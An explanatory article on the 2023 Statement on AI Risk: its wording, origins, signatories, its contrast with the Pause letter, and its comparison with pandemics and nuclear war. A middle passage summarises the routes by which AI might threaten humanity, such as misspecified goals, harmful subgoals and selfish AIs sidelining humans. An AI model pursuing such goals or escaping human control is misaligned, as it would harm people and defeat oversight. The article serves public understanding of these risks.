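# The 2023 Statement on AI Risk and Its Comparison with Pandemics and Nuclear War

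## What did the Statement say, and how did it come about?

The Statement on AI Risk ("the Statement") is a one-sentence public warning about artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The signing page, *Statement on AI Risk*, gives the full sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

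Hundreds of people had signed by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so the call to guard against AI came partly from people building the most powerful systems. The Statement is only 22 words long, so understanding what signatories agreed to requires reading each phrase closely.

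### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" a harm means making it less likely or less severe. Extinction has no milder version, so here the word can only mean lowering the probability. It doesn't specify by how much or by what method. A halt to AI research would count, as would a licensing law or a better way of testing AI systems before release. The word presupposes little more than that the probability is above zero. David Krueger, the computer scientist who proposed the Statement, told Mattila in a 2026 interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he thinks the end of humanity is more likely than not on the current course. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could also have signed honestly, provided they thought that risk worth a worldwide effort.

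"Extinction" is the strictest word in the sentence. Extinction risk is the chance that an event or process kills every human being, so it excludes a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors. Taken literally, the Statement also leaves out several other outcomes that worry the same people. For example, Krueger described to Mattila a world in which AI systems run things and humans survive in smaller numbers at the edge of society, treated roughly as people now treat pets or farm animals.

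"From AI" is much looser. It covers both a system that acts against its makers' wishes and a person who uses a system to build a weapon. It sets no level of capability either, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specified that it meant advanced, future systems. This combination of an alarming noun and an open-ended cause drew an early complaint from a professor of AI in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. The professor supported reducing any such risk, but thought the wording was bound to create alarm and wanted the concerns stated more specifically.

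"Should be a global priority" is a recommendation, not a forecast. "Global" implies that no single company or country can do the work alone, though the sentence doesn't say who should do it. CAIS called the work "a" priority, which left room for others, so signatories did not have to agree that it came first. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, later ranked this work above every other effort at resilience, arguing that the rest are meaningless if humanity dies out.

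The Statement makes its comparison with the word "alongside". On the most natural reading, this means that governments and others should give extinction risk from AI the kind of attention that pandemics and nuclear war already get. It does not imply that the dangers are equally large or equally likely, or that the same measures would work against them. CAIS went further in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the risk, and a stronger one than the signatories had endorsed.

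The Statement next refers to "other societal-scale risks". The word "other" puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS supplied the term "societal-scale", which it also uses to describe its mission of reducing such risk from AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* includes a request for examples of these risks. The Statement doesn't specify how much harm makes a risk societal-scale.

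Global catastrophic risk is a more established term for roughly the same idea. It means the chance of serious harm on a worldwide scale, which includes every extinction risk but also events like COVID-19, which killed millions of people without threatening the survival of the species. Whether a nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill everyone is disputed, but most pandemics and many imaginable nuclear wars plainly would not. The Statement therefore begins with a narrow class of risk, extinction, and ends with a much wider one. Only the wider class certainly includes its two examples, pandemics and nuclear war.

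In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, one person objected that nuclear war cannot cause extinction and so does not belong beside AI. Another commenter reported that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist who had signed, had since posted something like a retraction. According to the commenter, Schneier explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". This is a secondhand account of one signatory, but Schneier seems to have endorsed the comparison without quite endorsing the reference to extinction.

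### What the sentence leaves out

The Statement gives no probability or date for extinction from AI, and it specifies no mechanism, culprit or remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out most of these omissions on the day the Statement was released. CAIS deliberately left these details out so that people who disagreed about them could all sign.

The Statement hides the most disagreement by not specifying how AI might cause extinction. People could sign it with different mechanisms in mind, or none. Shortly before the release, CAIS had published a discussion of Bengio's views on how an AI might come to threaten humanity, and DW summarised four routes from it. A malicious person might instruct an AI to do harm. People might specify a goal badly, and the AI might draw the wrong conclusion from it. An AI with an acceptable goal might pursue it through subgoals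 that do too much harm. Or something like evolutionary pressure might favour selfish AIs, as it favours selfish behaviour in animals. Krueger, by contrast, told Mattila that he sees many of these problems as more social than technical in origin. In his account, companies and states that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that keep humans in charge, until humans decide very little.

The signatories disagreed just as much about remedies. Bengio recommended more safety research and, for the time being, a ban on AIs that pursue goals in the real world. Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. Neither proposal appears in the sentence. It describes the risk as coming "from AI", without mentioning the companies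 building it. Because "mitigating" has no grammatical subject, the sentence also doesn't assign the task to anyone.

### The preamble and its two purposes

CAIS placed a four-sentence preamble above the one-sentence Statement. In it, CAIS acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public already discuss a broad range of "important and urgent risks from AI", but wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS hoped that a short statement would remove this obstacle and open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously.

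Common knowledge, in the technical sense, is a state in which everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. In a department of a hundred researchers, sixty might privately fear that AI could end very badly, while each believes that only two or three colleagues agree. Anyone who spoke up would risk looking like a crank, so nobody would, and each would take the silence as confirmation that few colleagues agreed. An anonymous survey would help a little, but a researcher who read it could still wonder whether colleagues had seen it or would admit to their answers. A public list of names helps more because everyone can read it and can see that the others can too.

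Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that even people inside AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", though many would express concern in private. He called the Statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Krueger has described the same silence from a junior researcher's perspective. Both organisers were campaigning, which gave them reason to believe that a quiet majority agreed with them. The number of prominent people who signed suggests that there was more concern in private than in public, but it doesn't show how much of the field shared that concern.

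To create common knowledge, CAIS also had to verify and publish the signatures. It checked each one by email or through personal contact, which took time. One commenter on LessWrong complained that no new names had appeared since at least the day before the launch. He argued that it is more useful for an academic to learn who has signed at their own university than to learn that Hinton has. A volunteer replied that a team was verifying and publishing names as fast as it could.

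The preamble's wording also affects how to read the list. CAIS referred there to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks" and did not use the word "extinction". The milder phrase is closer to what Schneier apparently thought he was endorsing.

### From Krueger's idea to the release

Krueger gave his version of the origin in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that in 2012 he came across deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, through Hinton's online lectures, and concluded that it might produce AI far more capable than humans within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, already afraid that such systems could cause human extinction and hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry. He found that almost nobody was thinking about the risk. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers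 feared for their careers if they raised it.

Outside events began to weaken the taboo in the winter of 2022–23. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people were soon using, and in March 2023 it released a more capable model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed this Pause letter, but Roose noted that few of the signatures came from the leading laboratories.

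Ridicule was still common. When a reporter asked at a White House briefing whether it was crazy to worry that AI might kill literally everyone on Earth, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress a laugh. Krueger (2023) opened *Facing AI extinction*, an April comment piece for New Scientist, with that laugh. He wrote that the answer to the reporter's question was unfortunately no, and asked why more experts were not speaking up when progress was so rapid.

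Krueger, then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, responded to the silence with the Statement. He proposed asking people to sign a single sentence instead of a longer letter. "I initiated a statement", he told the Canadian committee, and he has used the same verb in interviews. The Center for AI Safety described the text as its own work in its newsletter a week after the release. The two claims are compatible, because Krueger brought the proposal and Hendrycks and his staff turned it into a published document with a list of verified names.

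The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was well placed to issue the Statement. *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, divides the center's work into research, field-building (drawing more people into AI safety and equipping them) and advocacy, and counts the Statement as advocacy. CAIS had also been giving safety researchers free access to computing power since February 2023, so it had working ties with academics.

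Roose reported that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. The order probably mattered, since it is easier for employees to sign a warning about their employer's product when Hinton's name is already on it.

May 2023 was a good time to ask people to sign the Statement. Hinton left Google at the start of the month, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the harms AI might do. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for government intervention. About a week before the Statement's release, he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international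 body for AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By then, a chief executive who signed the Statement would add little to what Altman had already told Congress.

CAIS released the sentence on Tuesday 30 May. According to DW, the date was chosen to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI regulation, although CAIS did not mention the meeting in its press release. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) introduced the sentence, which came two months after the Pause letter, as "yet another warning". Goudarzi and Roose both reported more than 350 signatories on the first day, and later that year TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reported more than 500 academics and industry leaders.

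## Why did one sentence win signatures that a longer letter had not?

The Statement won over people who had not signed the Pause letter, including some who run the companies that a pause would have stopped. On the day of the Statement's release, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter had signed the second, among them Altman, Hassabis and Hinton. The Pause letter still has dozens of times as many signatures, with 31,810 shown on the Future of Life Institute's page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

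### The two texts

The Pause letter runs to about 590 words. It begins by describing AI laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers cannot understand or reliably control. Four rhetorical questions follow, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. The letter then calls on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories don't act quickly.

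The letter also asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking that developers followed them. It wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. It called on developers to help governments put seven measures in place, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Anyone who signed therefore endorsed both an account of what had gone wrong in the industry and a long programme for fixing it.

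| | Pause letter | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 590 words | 22 words |
| Main request | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Priority for reducing extinction risk from AI |
| Further requests | A government moratorium as a fallback, safety protocols, redirected research, seven governance measures | None |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, then governments | Not specified |
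| Names at launch | Some false names on the list | Email or personal confirmation of each name |

The false names appeared because someone shared the Pause letter on social media before its organisers were ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged this, said it had improved its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also explained that its staff had drafted the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. All other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, so anyone who disliked a clause could only accept all 590 words or decline to sign.

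### The people who signed only one

Altman's objection to the Pause letter was fairly narrow. At an MIT event in April 2023, he said that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Business Insider, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2023), but also that he really agreed with parts of its thrust (Business Today, 2023). Meyer observed that the 22-word statement hardly contains more technical nuance, but that it leaves out the call for a pause.

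Eliezer Yudkowsky had the opposite complaint. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He declined to sign the Pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He said a six-month moratorium would be better than none but would not solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety lists both him and Altman as signatories of the Statement.

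Musk signed only the Pause letter. Meyer remarked that neither Musk nor Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the Statement, but did not say why. Musk's reason was probably not that he thought the danger was imaginary. Later in 2023 he launched an AI company, xAI, and took on Hendrycks as its safety adviser. Hendrycks told TIME that Musk agreed at their first meeting that "we should not try to win the extinction race".

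Fortune (2023) named two chief executives of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, among more than 1,100 early signatories of the Pause letter, and both also signed the Statement. So running an AI company did not rule out calling for a pause. The leading firms had more to lose, because the letter proposed GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as the threshold. The institute wrote that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to the idea in a podcast interview reported by Mollman (2023). Two months later James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed the Statement.

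More than the wording changed between the letter in March and the Statement in May. Hinton held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google, according to Meyer, and he left only in May. His resignation, as well as the shorter text, therefore helps explain why he signed the Statement.

### Who signed the Statement

The Center for AI Safety later listed well over 600 names, up from about 350 on the first day. University staff make up the largest group. Many other signatories came from the three companies whose chief executives signed at the launch, with about 60 from Google DeepMind, about 30 from OpenAI and about 15 from Anthropic. They included founders, heads of research and engineers. Their signatures are the clearest contrast with the Pause letter, which, as Roose reported, had few from the leading laboratories.

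The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was especially proud of the signatories' range of disciplines. Its press release called them a "historic coalition" of AI experts with philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate. The signatories included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Several had spent their careers on one of the two dangers in the comparison, such as Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. Bill Gates also signed, as did a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes.

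Most of the best-known signatories are from North America and Britain. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did researchers at the Chinese companies ByteDance and SenseTime and an official of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. Others came from South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and South Africa. This range matters because the statement is about a "global" priority, and a common reply to proposals for restraint is that China would not take part. A handful of Chinese academics cannot speak for their government, but their signatures show that people outside the West were worried too.

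CAIS sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but these labels are only a rough guide. It lists a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist and Altman as an other notable figure. A machine-learning researcher's signature is some evidence of what the technology might do, while a musician's or a constitutional lawyer's shows only that the concern had spread.

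Meta stands out among the large AI companies because its leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its release. Roose also noted the absence of Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun has argued publicly against the fear of extinction. Two Meta employees, the marketing director and a research scientist, did sign, so the company evidently did not stop all its staff from signing. Others there may not have signed because they disagreed, were cautious about their employer's view, or never received the request.

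### What each added demand costs

Hendrycks gave two reasons for keeping the text short. He told Roose that CAIS did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message" for readers. Meyer reported his other reason, that potential signatories of a longer text "might object to small details".

A little arithmetic shows how quickly such objections can add up. Take 100 people, of whom 90 accept the core claim that the danger deserves worldwide attention. A text that makes only this claim can win 90 signatures. Now add five demands, each acceptable to 80% of those people, and suppose that nobody signs unless they accept all five. If accepting one demand has no bearing on accepting another, the first demand leaves 72 signatories, the second about 58, the third 46, the fourth 37 and the fifth about 29:

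90 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 29

If the same people accept every demand, the letter loses signers only once and 72 sign. If each demand puts off a different fifth of the 90, nobody signs. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the number of signatures lost depends on whether the same people object to each demand, as well as on how unpopular each demand is. If a letter listed 30 interventions and 95% of people accepted each one, again independently, only about 19 of the 100 would sign.

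Altman and Yudkowsky were close to the hardest pair to unite behind one demand. Altman thought the proposed pause too crude and Yudkowsky thought it too weak, so no change to its length or scope was likely to satisfy both. A stricter pause would have pleased Yudkowsky but driven Altman further away. The simplest way to get both signatures was to remove the demand for a pause.

But the arithmetic holds only if one unacceptable demand is enough to make a person refuse to sign. Interviews with people who signed the Pause letter suggest that many were willing to sign despite such objections.

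### What the Pause letter's signatories believed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the Pause letter why they had signed it. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, offering a 30-minute interview or a questionnaire. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

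Very few of the interviewees had signed because they expected a six-month pause. Some doubted that a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said he had weighed the letter up and found that "on average" its sentiment matched his own.

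Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority of the interviewees did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and that only a few agreed with its existential focus, though they give no exact count. The interviewees talked instead about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies, and engineers releasing products they did not understand. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who wanted to deal with the dangers already present. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

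The interviewees all wanted to slow the field down and make somebody pay attention. Some wanted to reach developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public.

This small study was written for a university course and not peer reviewed, and its authors admit that their sample is biased. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and those with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves. More importantly for Hendrycks's argument, they interviewed only people who had signed the letter. They credit its concrete proposal with bringing these people together, but their sample excluded anyone who had declined to sign because of that proposal.

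The study still shows that not everyone follows the strict rule in the worked example. Vardi could sign a letter he mostly disagreed with because nothing in it would have required him to change his own work. But if Altman had signed, reporters would have immediately asked him when OpenAI was going to stop training. Adding a demand to a text probably deters few bystanders from signing, but many of the people who would have to carry it out. This would explain why the Pause letter collected thousands of names but so few from the leading laboratories.

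### One sentence, many reasons

A text without details also lets people supply their own. At least six of the people who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec went on to sign the Statement: Vardi, Rosman, Phillip Isola, Andrew Barto, Alessandro Saffiotti and Steve Petersen. Vardi signed even though he had declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to talk about other things. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have appealed to him more than the word "extinction". He and Isola had both mentioned in their interviews the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

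Security technologist Bruce Schneier explained why he signed in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted on 1 June 2023, two days after the Statement's release, after headlines about extinction surprised him. His post confirms the second-hand account that had circulated on LessWrong. He does not think that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He thinks it poses a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which he described as "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had taken the Statement to mean that. When he agreed to sign, he thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

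Schneier read the word "extinction" carelessly, but his reading of the rest of the sentence was natural. Someone who thinks civilisation would survive a pandemic or a nuclear war can easily take "alongside" to mean that AI is a risk of the same kind, and pass over the opening phrase. The comparison made the statement easy to sign, but it also made it easy for readers to miss the word "extinction", the strongest in the sentence.

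The environmentalist Bill McKibben had another reason. Meyer asked him why he had signed when a new alarm might draw attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. That reason for heeding warnings early would apply to almost any serious danger.

Hendrycks, by contrast, signed his own organisation's sentence and told TIME that he expected an international arms race over AI unless countries coordinated. He said such a race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed all or most of humanity. He and Schneier signed the same 22 words but disagree about almost everything those words leave open. A letter that gave a probability or described how the catastrophe would happen would have lost one of their signatures.

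### Why a public list helps

The list of names was itself a reason to sign, because it made it common knowledge that others shared the concern, which made the concern easier to voice. Each signature can also prompt more. Ten researchers in one laboratory might all hold the same worry but differ in nerve. The boldest would sign alone, the next if one colleague had signed, the third if two had, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine. If the list is public, all ten end up signing. If the boldest is away, none of them signs, even though their opinions are the same as before.

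This is why it was useful to have Hinton's name early. The short text also helped, because a researcher who saw a respected name under a single sentence knew what that person had endorsed. Someone who signed a 590-word letter might agree with the pause, with the liability rules, or, like Rosman, only with the general mood.

A list works in this way only if readers trust it. Surprising names are the ones that change minds, and after the leak, readers of the Pause letter had reason to wonder whether those names were real. CAIS avoided the problem by checking each name before publishing it.

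Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* similarly reported that CAIS released the sentence after convincing major industry players to go public. The phrase is an exaggeration for Altman, at least. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted his blog post from February 2023, three months before the Statement, which said that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AI matching human abilities "are existential". The phrase fits lesser-known employees and academics better, since they had more to fear from colleagues' ridicule and had usually said less in public.

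The Pause letter had also made the Statement easier to sign. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market. By the end of May, thousands of professors and executives had already signed that more demanding text, and newspapers had argued about it for two months. Some of the Statement's success may therefore be due to the earlier letter, which drew most of the initial ridicule. No experiment separates this effect from that of the wording, because CAIS never offered the same people a long and a short version at the same time.

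### What a signature proves

A verified signature shows that a person was willing to put their name to the sentence in public. That was informative because many researchers in the field had kept quiet. It is weaker evidence of what the person believes. Schneier did sign, for example, but his signature did not mean he thought AI might cause human extinction.

It is not known how many other signatories resembled him. Schneier's post quoted three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. Schneier agreed, but the critics were giving their own opinion, not survey results, and people who believe this can still sincerely fear extinction in the longer run. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews make it plausible that a fair number of signatories had other dangers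 in mind. But those interviews concerned a different text, which gave signatories more to disagree with and also raised more present-day concerns they could share, whereas the word "extinction" is harder to overlook in a single sentence.

So CAIS created less common knowledge than it may have appeared to. The sentence's loose wording attracted more signatories but made each signature harder to interpret. Readers could see that several hundred prominent people had endorsed the sentence, but not how likely any of them thought extinction was or how much they would give up to prevent it.

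Signing the Statement committed a company to almost nothing. A chief executive who supported the Pause letter would have been calling on his own firm to halt a specific kind of work for a specific time, and outsiders could have checked whether it did. The Statement sets no deadline, budget or test that a company could fail. Meyer suspected that this was much of its appeal to executives such as Altman and Amodei, because it emphasised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. Critics soon took that suspicion further. Even if the executives' motives were good, they could sign and go on building larger models the next day. More junior employees committed their companies to even less, since they signed as individuals with a job title after their names.

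Hendrycks expected the policies to come later. He told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that he hoped the sentence would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". In the meantime, a signatory could sincerely fear the race between AI companies and still take part in it. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed. Around the time of the Statement, the newsletter that Hendrycks edited had warned that a new company from Musk would probably intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then became xAI's adviser, for one dollar a year and no equity. He told TIME that the warning still stood, and that he would rather be advising the company on how to make its systems as safe as possible.

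## Why were pandemics and nuclear war chosen for the comparison?

Neither the signing page nor the press release explains why the Statement names only pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers. Krueger did not explain the choice either when he described the sentence's origin to the Canadian committee. Hendrycks discussed both examples in the week of the release, and his remarks show what he wanted people to conclude from them. Most other explanations, including those for why climate change was left out, come from people who did not organise the Statement.

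### How Hendrycks used the two examples

Hendrycks treated COVID-19 as a reason to prepare early for AI. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he said pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions to keep AI from catching people off guard. Readers in May 2023 needed little persuading, because they had recently seen schools and borders close within weeks over a danger few of them had ever thought about.

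The example also helped answer the objection that the chatbots of 2023 could hardly wipe out humanity. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused this sort of concern, and that he wanted to deal with the risks before a catastrophe instead of after one.

Hendrycks used nuclear weapons as an example of scientists worrying about their own work. The press release quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, recalling that "we knew the world would not be the same". Hendrycks added that people working on AI needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. He told O'Brien that those conversations took place in the 1930s. The parallel suited Hinton and Bengio, who headed the list of signatories and had also helped create the technology they were warning about.

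Oppenheimer, however, was recalling the first test, in July 1945, after the bomb had been built. The best-known warning of the 1930s was a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Einstein in 1939, about the chance that Germany would build a bomb. That warning sped up the race to build nuclear weapons by helping to start the American bomb project.

Hendrycks also used nuclear war as an example of success. He said in the release that the world "has successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of it, and asked for the same level of effort on AI. He could not have used COVID-19 to make that point, because he was citing it as a case of poor preparation. But COVID-19 had the advantage of being recent enough that almost everyone in 2023 remembered it, whereas few people remembered Hiroshima.

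In interviews he talked more about the nuclear arms race than about the treaties. He told ABC that everyone recognises a nuclear arms race as bad for the world, and that people needed to see an AI arms race as dangerous too. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he said that companies and countries were building ever more powerful systems that they did not know how to control, and that "we did the same with nuclear weapons". He came closest to explaining the purpose of the comparison when he said he hoped the Statement would start a conversation so that AI could be "addressed like those other global priorities, like international agreements or regulation".

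He uses nuclear history both as an example of cooperation that governments can copy and as a warning about an arms race that nearly ended in disaster. If the second account is right, the world survived partly by luck. The Center for AI Safety gives this second account on its page about AI risk. It says the world narrowly avoided nuclear war more than a dozen times, and that in several cases a single person prevented it. Its example is a Soviet submarine that American forces attacked with depth charges near Cuba in 1962. The captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer refused to agree. Both accounts can be true, since governments negotiated many of their agreements after such scares, but the press release mentions only the cooperation.

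Hendrycks later extended the nuclear comparison from treaties to deterrence. With Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he wrote a paper proposing a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* explains the name as a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. In the AI version, states would not try to gain dominance because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The paper came too late to explain the choice made in 2023, but it shows that his interest in the nuclear comparison went beyond publicity.

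### The nuclear precedent earlier that month

Two weeks before the Statement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #6* summarised research on what AI treaties could learn from nuclear arms control. The main difficulty is letting each country verify that the others are keeping their promises. Under nuclear agreements, countries have reported all their uranium and let an international agency inspect almost any site. According to the newsletter, there is no publicly known case in which the strongest of these verification systems missed a major violation.

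States often resist inspection because it might expose military secrets. The newsletter described how negotiators addressed this in New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia signed in 2010, which let inspectors count warheads hidden under protective covers without learning how they were built. The newsletter also noted that thorough verification systems took decades and some close calls to develop, and that weaker ones came first. It concluded that people should soon begin testing ways to verify AI agreements, even on a small scale.

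Nuclear arms control was an imperfect example when the statement was published, since Russia had suspended its participation in New START three months earlier. McNamara (2024) observed in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that analogies with nuclear arms control came back for AI just as several of the treaties had collapsed.

About a week before the Statement, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting civilian material to weapons. The AI body would have authority to inspect systems and require audits for any project above a set level of capability or computing power.

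The proposal also called for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project for them to join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year, with the new body enforcing the limit. Altman signed both this proposal and the Statement, which was much less specific.

In a post a week before the Statement, OpenAI, whose chief executive would sign it, cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents for acting before a disaster. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could be used to make a dangerous germ. The post probably didn't influence the Statement's wording, since CAIS must have settled on a sentence earlier to collect and check several hundred signatures. More likely, both texts drew on comparisons already familiar to people who worried about AI.

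The IAEA was an imperfect model even for its admirers. Quartz noted that North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that in 2019 the agency's director general said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

### Earlier lists of the same dangers

Scientists had warned about extinction before. In 1955 eleven prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists, signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. They warned that nuclear war might end the human race. The appeal led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger. Later in 2023, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's website, included the manifesto among its lessons for AI.

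The Statement resembles the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto in relying on a few famous names and in warning of extinction. But CAIS mentioned Oppenheimer in its press release and not the manifesto, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the organisers had it in mind. The manifesto warned about weapons that governments already had, while the Statement is mainly about systems that nobody had built.

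Nuclear war appeared on a single list with AI and disease much later. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay on what he called existential risks, those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. His category of sudden extinction included nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered disease. Runaway global warming was further down the same list. The Statement's call for "a global priority" resembles the title of his 2013 essay, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", whether or not Krueger or CAIS took the phrase from there.

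*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) collects chapters by 25 experts on the gravest dangers of the century, including one on each of the Statement's three dangers. According to the book's contents list, Edwin Kilbourne covered pandemics and Joseph Cirincione covered nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, 15 years before he signed the Statement. In the headings listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, pandemics and AI appear with climate change under "Risks from unintended consequences", while nuclear war comes in a later part on hostile acts. The Statement thus groups pandemics with nuclear war, which the book had put in different parts, and omits climate change, which the book had grouped with AI and pandemics.

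Even a reviewer for the journal Disaster Prevention and Management found the collection odd. In a 2009 review with the same title as the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the reviewer wrote that hazard specialists get used to thinking about the unthinkable, but maybe not to the same extent as these contributors. Among the unlikely dangers, the reviewer listed hostile AI after asteroids and shortly before an invasion by space aliens.

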